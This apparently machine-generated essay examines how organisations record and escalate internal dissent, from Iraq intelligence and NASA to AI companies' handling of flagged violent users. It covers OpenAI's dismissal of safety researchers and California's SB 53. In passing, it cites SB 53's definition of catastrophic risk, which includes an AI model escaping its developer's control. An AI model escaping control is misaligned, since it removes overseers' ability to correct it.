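INR's dissent on the nuclear programme, the main dispute, appeared at the end of the classified summary, so anyone who read the whole summary could have learned of it. But INR's doubts about the African uranium were in an annex near the back, far from the passage they contradicted. President Bush referred to the uranium reports in his State of the Union address in January 2003. That July, a White House official told reporters that Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had not read the whole estimate, including INR's note on the uranium.

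The public saw much less of the disagreement. On October 4, 2002, the CIA released an unclassified paper saying that most specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "some" thought they were for conventional weapons. It did not name the agencies, so readers could not know that the doubters included the government's centrifuge experts. The paper reflected INR's broader objection only in the word "most", in a statement that most analysts believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It omitted the dissent of the Air Force's intelligence chief, who had disputed that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

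Congress authorised the war a week later, by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Members could read the classified estimate in secure rooms, but The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had gone beyond the five-page summary. Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the dispute over the tubes when he addressed the United Nations in February 2003, but he sided with the majority, although INR was part of his department.

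The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The Senate Intelligence Committee found the same year that most of the estimate's major judgements were overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence. The committee criticised the CIA's paper for omitting caveats and the names of dissenting agencies, and analysts for failing to use red teams or devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against the prevailing view. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

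INR's dissent on the nuclear question was correct, and INR had recorded it with reasons before the decision, but it didn't prevent the war. Placing the dissent more prominently might not have prevented it either, because the administration had been preparing for war before anyone asked for the estimate, and nobody at INR or the Energy Department disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. But Bush's advisers could ignore the dissent without explaining why they thought it was wrong. An adviser required to answer it in writing would at least have had to find out who the government's centrifuge experts were and what they thought.

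### The dismissals of May 2025

In early 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government did not control the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. The assessment was dated February 26, according to The Spokesman-Review. About two weeks later, President Trump signed a proclamation based on the opposite claim, invoking the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport suspected members of the gang.

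After the assessment came to light, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director Tulsi Gabbard, asked the Council's acting chair, Michael Collins, to rethink it. In an April email that The New York Times obtained, Kent asked for more analysis and "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or Trump, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The Council reviewed the evidence again and reaffirmed its finding on April 7, The Daily Beast reported. This version recorded a partial dissent from the FBI, whose analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

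Asking for a second look isn't improper in itself. Officials can have legitimate or political reasons for doing so, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. New evidence would be a legitimate reason. Kent's wish to protect Gabbard and Trump was political, even if he also believed the analysis was weak.

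Gabbard dismissed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, on May 13, shortly after the government released a declassified version of the assessment. Her office said the two had opposed Trump and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, but it gave no examples, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Officials also said whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda (Colorado Politics, 2025). Gabbard moved the Council from the CIA's offices to ODNI's, which officials described as protection against politicization.

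If Collins had distorted intelligence to obstruct the president, removing him would have protected the integrity of the Council's work. The officials did not publish the complaints, so outsiders can't judge whether he did. The timing and Kent's email give critics good reason to suspect, but don't prove, that Gabbard dismissed the two for reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

Either way, Gabbard had the power to remove them, because members of the Council serve "at the pleasure of" the Director. The law requires the Council to print an agency's dissent, but it does not protect the job of the person in charge of printing it.

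Congress has since strengthened some safeguards and weakened others. A law passed in December 2025 requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of analysis. The same law ended the yearly briefings to Congress on reviews of finished assessments, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. A separate requirement for an annual report to Congress on complaints to ombudsmen will lapse in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

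Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring the Council's assessments in 2025, so fewer reports combined the agencies' views. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and an intelligence official told them that the CIA had recently begun to co-author some assessments again. When agencies don't write together, they have fewer chances to discover that they disagree, and a reader may see only one side.

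Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House intelligence committee from January 2027, said a survey required by law showed that staff had begun to "feel very real political pressure" in 2025. He also said there was evidence that analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics (*House Democrats to investigate Trump’s handling of US spy agencies*, The Straits Times, 2026). Himes is a political opponent of the president and the survey is not public, so his account needs checking, which his planned investigation may allow. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that analysts are learning from firings and lost security clearances that only silence will keep their jobs safe. If so, later estimates may contain fewer dissents even though analysts disagree as often as before.

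### The Dissent Channel and NASA's formal dissent

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Under the rules in force in 2024, the department's American employees could send a message opposing a foreign policy, and the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's in-house strategists, passed it to the secretary and other senior officials. The staff normally had to send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules banned reprisals but did not require the department to delay the policy while the employee waited. In July 2021, 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message, but Kabul fell about a month after they sent it, before 30 working days had passed.

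NASA sends disagreements up the chain of command. It strengthened its process after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing, which falling foam had damaged, but managers did not obtain them. Under the rules for space flight programmes that NASA adopted in 2021, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, and take the dispute to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. Engineering and safety officials have their own chain of command, so a project manager can't order them to agree. Managers should settle the dispute before acting, but a project manager may proceed "at risk" in the meantime after telling the next level up.

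Dissenters can still be overruled under this process. In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety formally recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off and damage it. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and launched anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight succeeded, although one safe flight is weak evidence of how large the risk was. Unlike Bush with INR's note on the uranium, Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why before he decided.

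### Genuine dissenters and devil's advocates

All these procedures are based on the assumption that hearing an objection improves a decision. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001). In each small group they studied, one member argued against the rest about a problem. That member really held the minority view in some groups and played one of three versions of a devil's advocate in others. Groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any version of the devil's advocate.

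A second experiment that Nemeth and other colleagues published that year suggests a reason. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed, while people who heard a genuine dissenter thought about both sides. A group can easily treat a devil's advocate as someone performing a duty, and feel afterwards that it has considered the alternatives.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found a similar effect among employees and managers, rather than students, in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002). They put 201 participants into groups of three and let each group choose what further information to read about a business decision. Groups whose members all agreed at the start mostly chose information that supported their preference. Including someone who really disagreed reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

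These experiments measured people's ideas and reading, not whether they made correct decisions. In a later study that came closer to measuring this, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, and divided the information so that no member could identify the best one alone. Groups that agreed on a wrong candidate at the start almost never found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when every member had begun with a wrong choice, because the disagreement made them share and examine more of what they knew.

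Devil's advocates are still worth having when everyone agrees. In a 1990 review of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they relied on an expert's unchallenged recommendation. So the red teams in the 2004 Act are probably better than nothing, but an agency should not substitute one for analysts who already disagree. Similarly, a company that asks one committee member to argue for a flagged user and another for the possible victim should, if possible, choose people who lean that way after reading the file.

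None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what people lose by dissenting. A student who annoys two strangers for an hour risks much less than Collins did.

### How publicity changed debate at the Federal Reserve

People may also speak differently if they know that outsiders will read their words. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, provided an unusually good test. Its staff recorded meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then destroyed the recordings. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the staff had kept transcripts going back to 1976. The committee agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years.

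*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compares what members of the Federal Open Market Committee said when they expected privacy with what they said once they expected publication. It covers meetings from 1989 to 1997 and records whether each member's comments supported or opposed Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members disagreed with him aloud far more often than they voted against him. After 1993, when they expected publication, they became less likely to voice disagreement.

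Meade and Stasavage attribute this to members' concern for their reputations. A member who contradicts a respected chairman in private and turns out to be wrong loses little, but the same mistake in a published transcript can make the member look incompetent. The explanation is plausible, but comparing the years before and after 1993 can't rule out other causes. The committee's membership and the economy also changed in those years, and members may have had less to disagree about.

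Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat addressed part of this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They used software that identifies the topics in a text to analyse transcripts from Greenspan's years as chairman, 1987 to 2006. They reasoned that publicity should affect newer members most, because those members still have reputations to make, so they compared how much newer and experienced members changed after 1993. A change in the economy would affect both groups, so it should mostly drop out of the comparison.

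Publicity led newer members to cover more topics and use more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared more carefully. It also led them to take less part in the debate about what to do about interest rates, and to keep closer to Greenspan's choice of topics. Hansen and colleagues also estimated how much each member's remarks influenced what others talked about later. Newer members became more influential by this measure after 1993, so the benefit of better preparation seems to have outweighed the harm from conformity.

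That result is encouraging, but it covers the topics people discussed, not whether the committee set better interest rates. The loss also came at the worst point in the meeting, when members were choosing what to do. When a company is deciding whether to call the police, a well-prepared investigator helps little if they keep quiet at that point.

The Federal Reserve had published the names of members who voted against a decision long before 1993, so the change affected the discussion and not the formal votes. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by recording each person's final position and reasons without transcribing the debate, though neither study tested that arrangement. The committee's members also knew when their words would become public, whereas a company's employees have to guess whether a court will order theirs released.

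## Escalating and recording a disagreement inside an AI company

An employee who thinks the company is about to ignore a would-be killer or report an innocent person needs a way to object before the decision takes effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published procedures for staff to raise concerns. These suit someone who has seen a colleague break a rule, but they are much less useful to a reviewer who has just been overruled about a user who may attack that night.

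### The routes that exist

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people at work. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and gives the report to an investigation team, which gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The person who made the report should normally get an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, OpenAI may check 30 to 45 days later whether anyone has punished the person who made the report for speaking up.

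OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its products could harm customers, other people or society. It wants staff to discuss concerns with colleagues first, but they can go to the Compliance team at any time or use the team's anonymous reporting line. Compliance then consults experts. It has to check that the right people are making the decision and have enough information, but not whether they are correct. Afterwards, it can close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

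That check could help. If OpenAI had applied it to the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, someone would have had to establish who had the authority to decide, and whether that person had read the messages or only a summary. But a terrible decision would still pass if the manager who made it was well informed and had the proper authority. OpenAI tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", which is true, but a manager could also use it to avoid reopening a case.

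All but one of Anthropic's published routes are narrower. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alerting system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on catastrophic risk. The company revised its procedure for reporting those breaches in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. According to Anthropic, the revision adds channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option should help people who are unsure what a rule means and don't want to accuse anyone.

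Under the version of the scaling policy in force until that February, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) of a possible breach. They could report the RSO's own conduct to one or more directors. The RSO had to update the board regularly on serious breaches and general trends. These arrangements presumably continue, since Anthropic presents the revision as an expansion.

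Neither company appears to offer a fast way to escalate a disagreement for a reviewer who loses an argument about a live case. If a reviewer at OpenAI loses one on a Friday evening, even a misconduct report might not be acknowledged until Tuesday, and OpenAI sets no deadline for safety concerns. SAG and the SSC exist to consider models, and a board committee could not meet within an hour to read one user's messages. At Anthropic, an analyst who wrongly dismisses a threat has probably not breached a policy on catastrophic risk. The emergency system is the most likely fast route, but Anthropic doesn't explain who answers an alert or whether staff can use the system to challenge a colleague's decision.

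Anonymity doesn't help much here either. If a dozen people have discussed an account, the manager who overruled them can probably guess who complained.

An overruled reviewer could also read OpenAI's policy as permission to take a more drastic step and call the police about a user, though OpenAI may not have intended this. Under the policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without telling the company first, and those authorities include law enforcement agencies. But the examples given are mostly agencies that regulate companies, and improper handling of user data counts as misconduct under the same policy. OpenAI should add a sentence saying whether staff may report users to the police, because a reviewer is most likely to look this up during an emergency.

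### A procedure for urgent cases

Take the user who had been complaining about a former manager and then wrote, "I'll be waiting for him tonight." In the sample allocation of decision rights, the reviewer could call the police if no investigator answered. Suppose instead that the investigator on duty does answer, reads the messages and refuses to make a referral, while the reviewer still believes the threat. A workable procedure from there would be:

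1. The reviewer writes two or three sentences stating what the two of them disagree about, which may be a fact, the chance of an attack or the meaning of the company's rule.
2. The case goes to the head of investigations or, failing that, to the deputy. Whoever takes it must have had no part in the refusal and must read the messages themselves.
3. That person has 15 minutes to decide, or less if the user has threatened to act sooner.
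4. Until then, the company takes whichever interim step would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong.
5. The decider writes down the reasons, and answers the specialist's argument if overruling one.

Writing out the disagreement will sometimes resolve it. If the reviewer puts the chance of an attack at 5% and the investigator, who thinks the line comes from a song, puts it below 0.1%, they can look up the song. If they agree about the danger but disagree about whether "imminent" means within the hour, more research into the user won't help, and the head can decide what the word means.

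The safer interim step depends on when the harm would happen. Suppose the head thinks there is a 2% chance of an attack tonight, an attack would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm (which does harm *H*), and a referral to the police has a 30% chance of preventing it. Calling now prevents 6*H* of expected harm and causes about 1*H* of expected harm to a harmless user. If another hour of checking would reduce the chance of prevention to 20%, the delay would add 2*H* of expected harm and avoid at most about 1*H*. So the company should call the police at once, carry on checking, and call again if the user turns out to be harmless. If the threat had no stated time, an hour's delay would add almost no expected harm, and holding the referral would be safer.

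In either case, while they wait, staff can suspend the account, save the conversation, find out which police force covers the user's address and draft the report. These steps commit the company to very little, and they allow staff to send a referral a minute after the decision.

If neither the head nor the deputy answers, the reviewer should call the police and tell them that a colleague disagreed. This lets the reviewer act over a colleague's objection without the head's or deputy's approval. The company can make that rare by paying people to be on call, and someone should review every such referral the next morning.

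The reviewer should get only one appeal that night. A reviewer who can keep asking until a manager agrees has nearly the power to act alone, which brings the problems of the unilateralist's curse.

The fast route also needs an entry condition, because a head of investigations could not settle every disagreement at 15 minutes' notice. In the invented pool of 5,000 flagged accounts, two equally good reviewers disagreed about 900. A dissenter should be able to use the fast route only if their own estimate is above the company's threshold and an attack could come before the ordinary process ends. In an ordinary case, someone who thinks a planned referral is a mistake can follow the same steps, with a short hold as the interim step.

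Written reasons matter most when the person overruling a specialist is more senior. A manager who thinks an attack is less likely than the specialist does can write down a lower estimate and the basis for it, and one who reads the rule differently can quote it. A manager whose real worry is publicity would have to admit it or make up a reason, and a false reason is easier to challenge than no reason. NASA's administrator heard his specialists' reasons before he launched Discovery against their advice, but a company also needs the manager's reasons for overruling the specialist in writing, because a new head of investigations who never met the people involved may later review the decision.

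### What goes into the decision record

A decision record is a file, written when a decision is made, that states the known facts, the options, the decision, the reasons for it and who made it. The invented example below concerns the same former manager, but here the user has not said when he might act, so the ordinary 24-hour deadline applies. The company in the example refers a user when the estimated chance of a deadly attack is 0.3% or more.

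| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | 0417, ordinary referral, escalated March 10 at 9:40 a.m. |
| Rule applied | Referral policy, version 6: refer at 0.3% or above |
| Facts known | Over nine evenings the user wrote angrily about a former manager, gave the manager's full name and workplace, and asked how to find out when he leaves the office. One message describes waiting in a car park. |
| Not known | Whether the user has a weapon; whether the car park scene belongs to a short story he began in January |
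| Options | Dismiss; ban; ban and refer now; ban and hold the referral while reading older conversations |
| Estimates, written separately | First investigator: 0.1–0.3%. Second investigator: 1–3%. |
| Committee's advice | Read the older conversations before deciding |
| Decision | Ban now and hold the referral until the deadline. Head of investigations, March 10 at 4:15 p.m. |
| Reasons | The user has named no day. The January conversations should show whether the scene is fiction. |
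| Dissent | Second investigator: "Refer today. Even halfway between our two estimates is far above 0.3%. He asked about the manager's real hours, and a story doesn't need those." |
| Answer to the dissent | "I accept the point about the average, and I will refer tomorrow unless the older conversations change it. I don't think one day adds much risk." |
| Reconsider | March 11 at 9:30 a.m. After that, at once if the user opens another account or the company lowers its threshold. |
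| Access and deletion | Investigators and the committee only; delete the messages after two years unless a legal hold applies |

Someone who opens this file in a year can see that the two investigators agreed on the rule but disagreed about whether one passage was fiction, and can test the head's answer. The midpoint of the two estimates is about 1%, so the dissenter was right that the case was over the threshold. But if an attack is equally likely on any day in the next eight months, a one-day delay adds very little risk, and the delay is worthwhile if reading the older conversations would clear more than one or two of every hundred harmless users like this one. The head's decision was defensible on those assumptions, provided somebody read the conversations by 9:30 the next morning.

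The dissent should be in the dissenter's own words, because a manager summarising it can easily reduce it to "some staff had concerns". The last part of the "reconsider" field could have prompted OpenAI to look again at the Tumbler Ridge account when it changed its criteria.

A form like this might take 20 minutes to fill in, which is too long in an emergency. The decider can instead record just the decision, the time, their own name and any dissent in the first hour, then add the rest the next day, marked as written later.

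### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff may not want to write down their objections, however the form is designed. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 1, Washenko (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* that the three had allegedly given information to an outside AI safety group.

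OpenAI defended the dismissals on October 9, writing that a thorough investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not publicly identify the policies or the information.

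The researchers had posted their own account the day before. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to SAG, the SSC and a third oversight group, describe three quite different situations:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
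- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter describes this as coordinated with directors and senior executives, and adds that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

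The researchers deny leaking to the press. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

The two sides contradict each other most directly on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still developing its policies during the breach investigation. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the rules that applied at the time. The January policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, but it doesn't specify what the contact person for an outside evaluator is authorised to disclose, which is the hard question in Korbak's case. OpenAI may have evidence about named former employees that it can't fairly publish, so its silence doesn't mean it has none.

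Critics pointed to the timing of the dismissals. Days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers. Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (quoted by Koch).

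All three cases concern how the researchers handled information, so they don't show that OpenAI punishes people for objecting inside the company. Its policy forbids such retaliation, which it defines to include subtle forms such as isolating someone. But the dismissals could still frighten an employee who is considering putting a strong objection in writing, whether or not they were justified. The letter's request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations seems reasonable even if every dismissal was justified.

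A written dissent can also make its author a suspect when somebody else leaks. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and gave it news articles to find which employees had access to the leaked information. *Anonymous Sources*, from the AI whistleblower-support organisation AIWI, attributes the story to a single unnamed person in a February 2026 report. Companies are entitled to look for leaks, but someone who has carefully written down why a user is dangerous will probably be near the top of the search results if a similar argument appears in a newspaper. A log of everyone who opened the record would offer some protection by showing how many others could have passed it on.

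### What California's whistleblower law protects

California passed a law in 2025 that protects some of these employees. Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, extends the state's whistleblower protections and requires the most advanced AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

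SB 53's main protection is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem (FindLaw, 2026).

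An employee who sues only has to show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so.

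Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports and responses at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. OpenAI issued its policy 11 days after the law took effect. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the review is over but doesn't mention monthly updates, although it may provide them.

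These rules give almost no protection to a reviewer who objects to a decision about one violent user. Section 1107 of the Labor Code on FindLaw (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The AI model must also have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The Tumbler Ridge shooting doesn't meet this definition because it had fewer than 50 victims and was carried out by a person, not an AI model. An employee who warns that an unreleased model keeps escaping researchers' control has a much better chance of protection.

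California's general whistleblower law covers all employees and any suspected violation of law, but it may not help this reviewer either. If OpenAI is right that it had no legal duty to warn the police, it did not break the law by deciding not to warn them.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies further gaps:

- Contractors have no protection, though AI companies often rely on them for safety work.
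- Outside evaluators have none either.
- An employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but needs the stronger "reasonable cause" to be protected if the company works out who they are and punishes them.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, against up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

LawAI considers the fine far too small to deter a large developer, but notes that an employee can also sue for damages. In January 2026, it counted OpenAI as the only developer publicly known to be in the "large" category, though others may have qualified since.

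The list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or evaluators such as METR. In the October dismissals, SB 53's own protections would therefore probably not have covered Korbak's conversation with METR, even if Korbak had been warning of a catastrophe.

The public will learn little about how employees use the law. Their reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined reports (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*), which could at least show whether any employees are making reports.

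### What a court can make the company hand over

Companies have their own reason to dislike written dissent. In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other if the effort of producing them is proportionate to the case. This process, called discovery, covers emails, chat messages and internal forms. A judge can penalise a company that refuses to hand over documents, even if they are embarrassing or confidential. The judge may limit who sees them, but documents that become evidence often end up in public. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could obtain the employees' messages about the account through discovery.

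The main exception is lawyer-client privilege. It protects confidential communications between a company's employees and its lawyers when their purpose is to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this can include communications with ordinary employees as well as top executives, but also that the facts themselves are not protected. An investigator who asks a lawyer whether the law allows a disclosure to the police is asking for legal advice. If the same investigator sends the head of investigations an estimate that a user has a 2% chance of killing someone, copying in a lawyer doesn't make the message privileged. (A separate rule gives some protection to documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.)

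OpenAI's lawyers and investigators reportedly argued about which cases to refer, and some of that debate may be hard to classify as either legal advice or opinion about danger. A lawyer who says a user sounds harmless is giving an opinion about danger, even if they also discuss privacy law. This is another reason to limit lawyers to legal questions.

A company that sends every disputed case through its legal department to try to keep the whole discussion privileged would usually have to give up that privilege to prove later that its staff had weighed the danger carefully. Courts don't let a party rely on the helpful parts of a confidential discussion and hide the rest. The privilege also belongs to the company, so a dissenter whose only written objection is in a privileged memo can't release it, even after the company publicly denies that anyone objected.

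### Whether it is safer to write less

A company can discourage employees from putting warnings in writing, as General Motors did. In 2008 it gave employees a list of 69 words and phrases to avoid when writing about possible defects, including "dangerous", "problem" and "safety". GM took more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that it eventually linked to 124 deaths. An inquiry GM commissioned found in 2014 that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

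The lawyers' worry has some basis. Plaintiffs will quote the most alarming sentence in a file, and a juror may be appalled to read that a company estimated a 0.2% chance that a user would kill someone and did nothing. A recorded dissent is also good evidence that the company knew of a danger. If courts adopted the narrow duty to warn suggested earlier, which depends on what the company's own reviewers believe, a written objection could make the company liable.

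A company that keeps no formal record still leaves evidence, because staff will discuss the case by email or chat. A court will have to rely on those messages, some of them careless, and on what people remember years later. A decision-maker who had good reasons may be unable to prove it.

In a negligence case, the court usually asks whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew at the time. A record made before the attack is the best protection against hindsight, because it shows which facts were missing, what the alternatives were, and that the person who decided had considered the objection. In case 0417, a jury might disagree with the head of investigations about waiting a day, but it would see that someone took the danger seriously. American courts are also more willing to accept records that a company makes routinely than ones it produces for a lawsuit, so a company that documents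 only its good decisions will benefit less from its records.

The company will still lose some cases it might have won without these records, most obviously when they show that a manager ignored a strong warning for a bad reason. The victims' families ought to be able to find that out, so the risk of losing is a poor reason not to keep records.

Deleting the evidence is riskier still, because a company must preserve relevant material once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side if electronic evidence is permanently lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. If the company meant to keep the evidence from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against it. Destroying records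 to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, Google had a duty to preserve evidence but still let employees turn off the history in their internal chats, which made messages disappear after 24 hours. In 2023 the judge allowed the jury to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic. OpenAI's January policy treats two things as misconduct: breaking a legal hold, which is an instruction to preserve records for a case, and using communication channels the company hasn't approved. Staff who follow the policy can't simply move a heated argument about a user to a private app with disappearing messages.

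Training can address much of the lawyers' concern without discouraging dissent. Staff can learn to write "he asked twice when the manager leaves work" instead of "this guy is a psycho", which is unfair to the user and gives a later reader no useful information. A company can reasonably ban insults and guesses about motives, but it shouldn't tell staff to avoid the word "danger".

### How long to keep users' conversations

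A good decision record contains some of the most private things a user has ever written, and most of these users are harmless. In the hypothetical pool, a company that kept every flagged conversation would hold the angry or despairing messages of 4,995 harmless people to have files on five attackers. Hackers could steal the messages, employees could browse them, and a court could order the company to produce them in a case unrelated to violence.

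European law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it for a stated purpose, and California has a similar rule. Both make some allowance for legal claims, but a company can't keep all its user data forever just because any user might later commit a serious crime. Courts can also make a company keep data longer than it planned. In 2025, a judge in The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted more than four months.

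The record should quote only the passages the decision depended on. It should also include enough of the surrounding conversation, including the chatbot's replies, for a reader to judge the tone. Full transcripts can be stored separately, with tighter access and an earlier deletion date. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so a 90-day retention period would be too short for a case in which staff seriously considered calling the police. Two years is a reasonable first guess, and the company should adjust it once it knows how long after a ban violent users tend to act.

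Cases that a reviewer dismisses in a minute need much less record-keeping. The company could delete the messages after a few weeks and keep only the date, probability band and outcome, without a name. In 2025, Anthropic used a similar arrangement for conversations its software had flagged as breaking its rules, keeping the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had finished an internal report on how changing its retention policies could improve its safeguards (Anthropic), but it did not say whether it planned to keep users' conversations longer.

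## Reviewing decisions afterwards

A decision record is useful only if somebody reviews it later. By then the reviewer often knows how the case ended, which makes it much harder to judge fairly what the staff did. The company also has to choose which records to review, because the cases that reach the news are a small and unrepresentative share of its decisions.

### How the outcome distorts a review

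*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) describes experiments in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account, while others also read which outcome had supposedly occurred. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

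In one group, students who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, people thought an outcome had been more likely if they believed it had happened. Their estimates rose by about 11 percentage points on average, and they rose even when the reported outcome was false. The relative increase was largest for unlikely outcomes, which is a problem for anyone reviewing a rare event such as a shooting.

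Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the account was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated it the most relevant of the 12 facts, but those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it much lower. A reviewer who knows that a user later attacked a former manager will probably dwell on the user's question about the manager's working hours and skim the messages about football.

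Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and asking people to set the outcome aside barely reduced it. When Fischhoff told another group to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the average rise was still about 9 points. It was also about 9 points when he asked people to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found a modest average effect. The bias is probably real, but it may be smaller than Fischhoff found.

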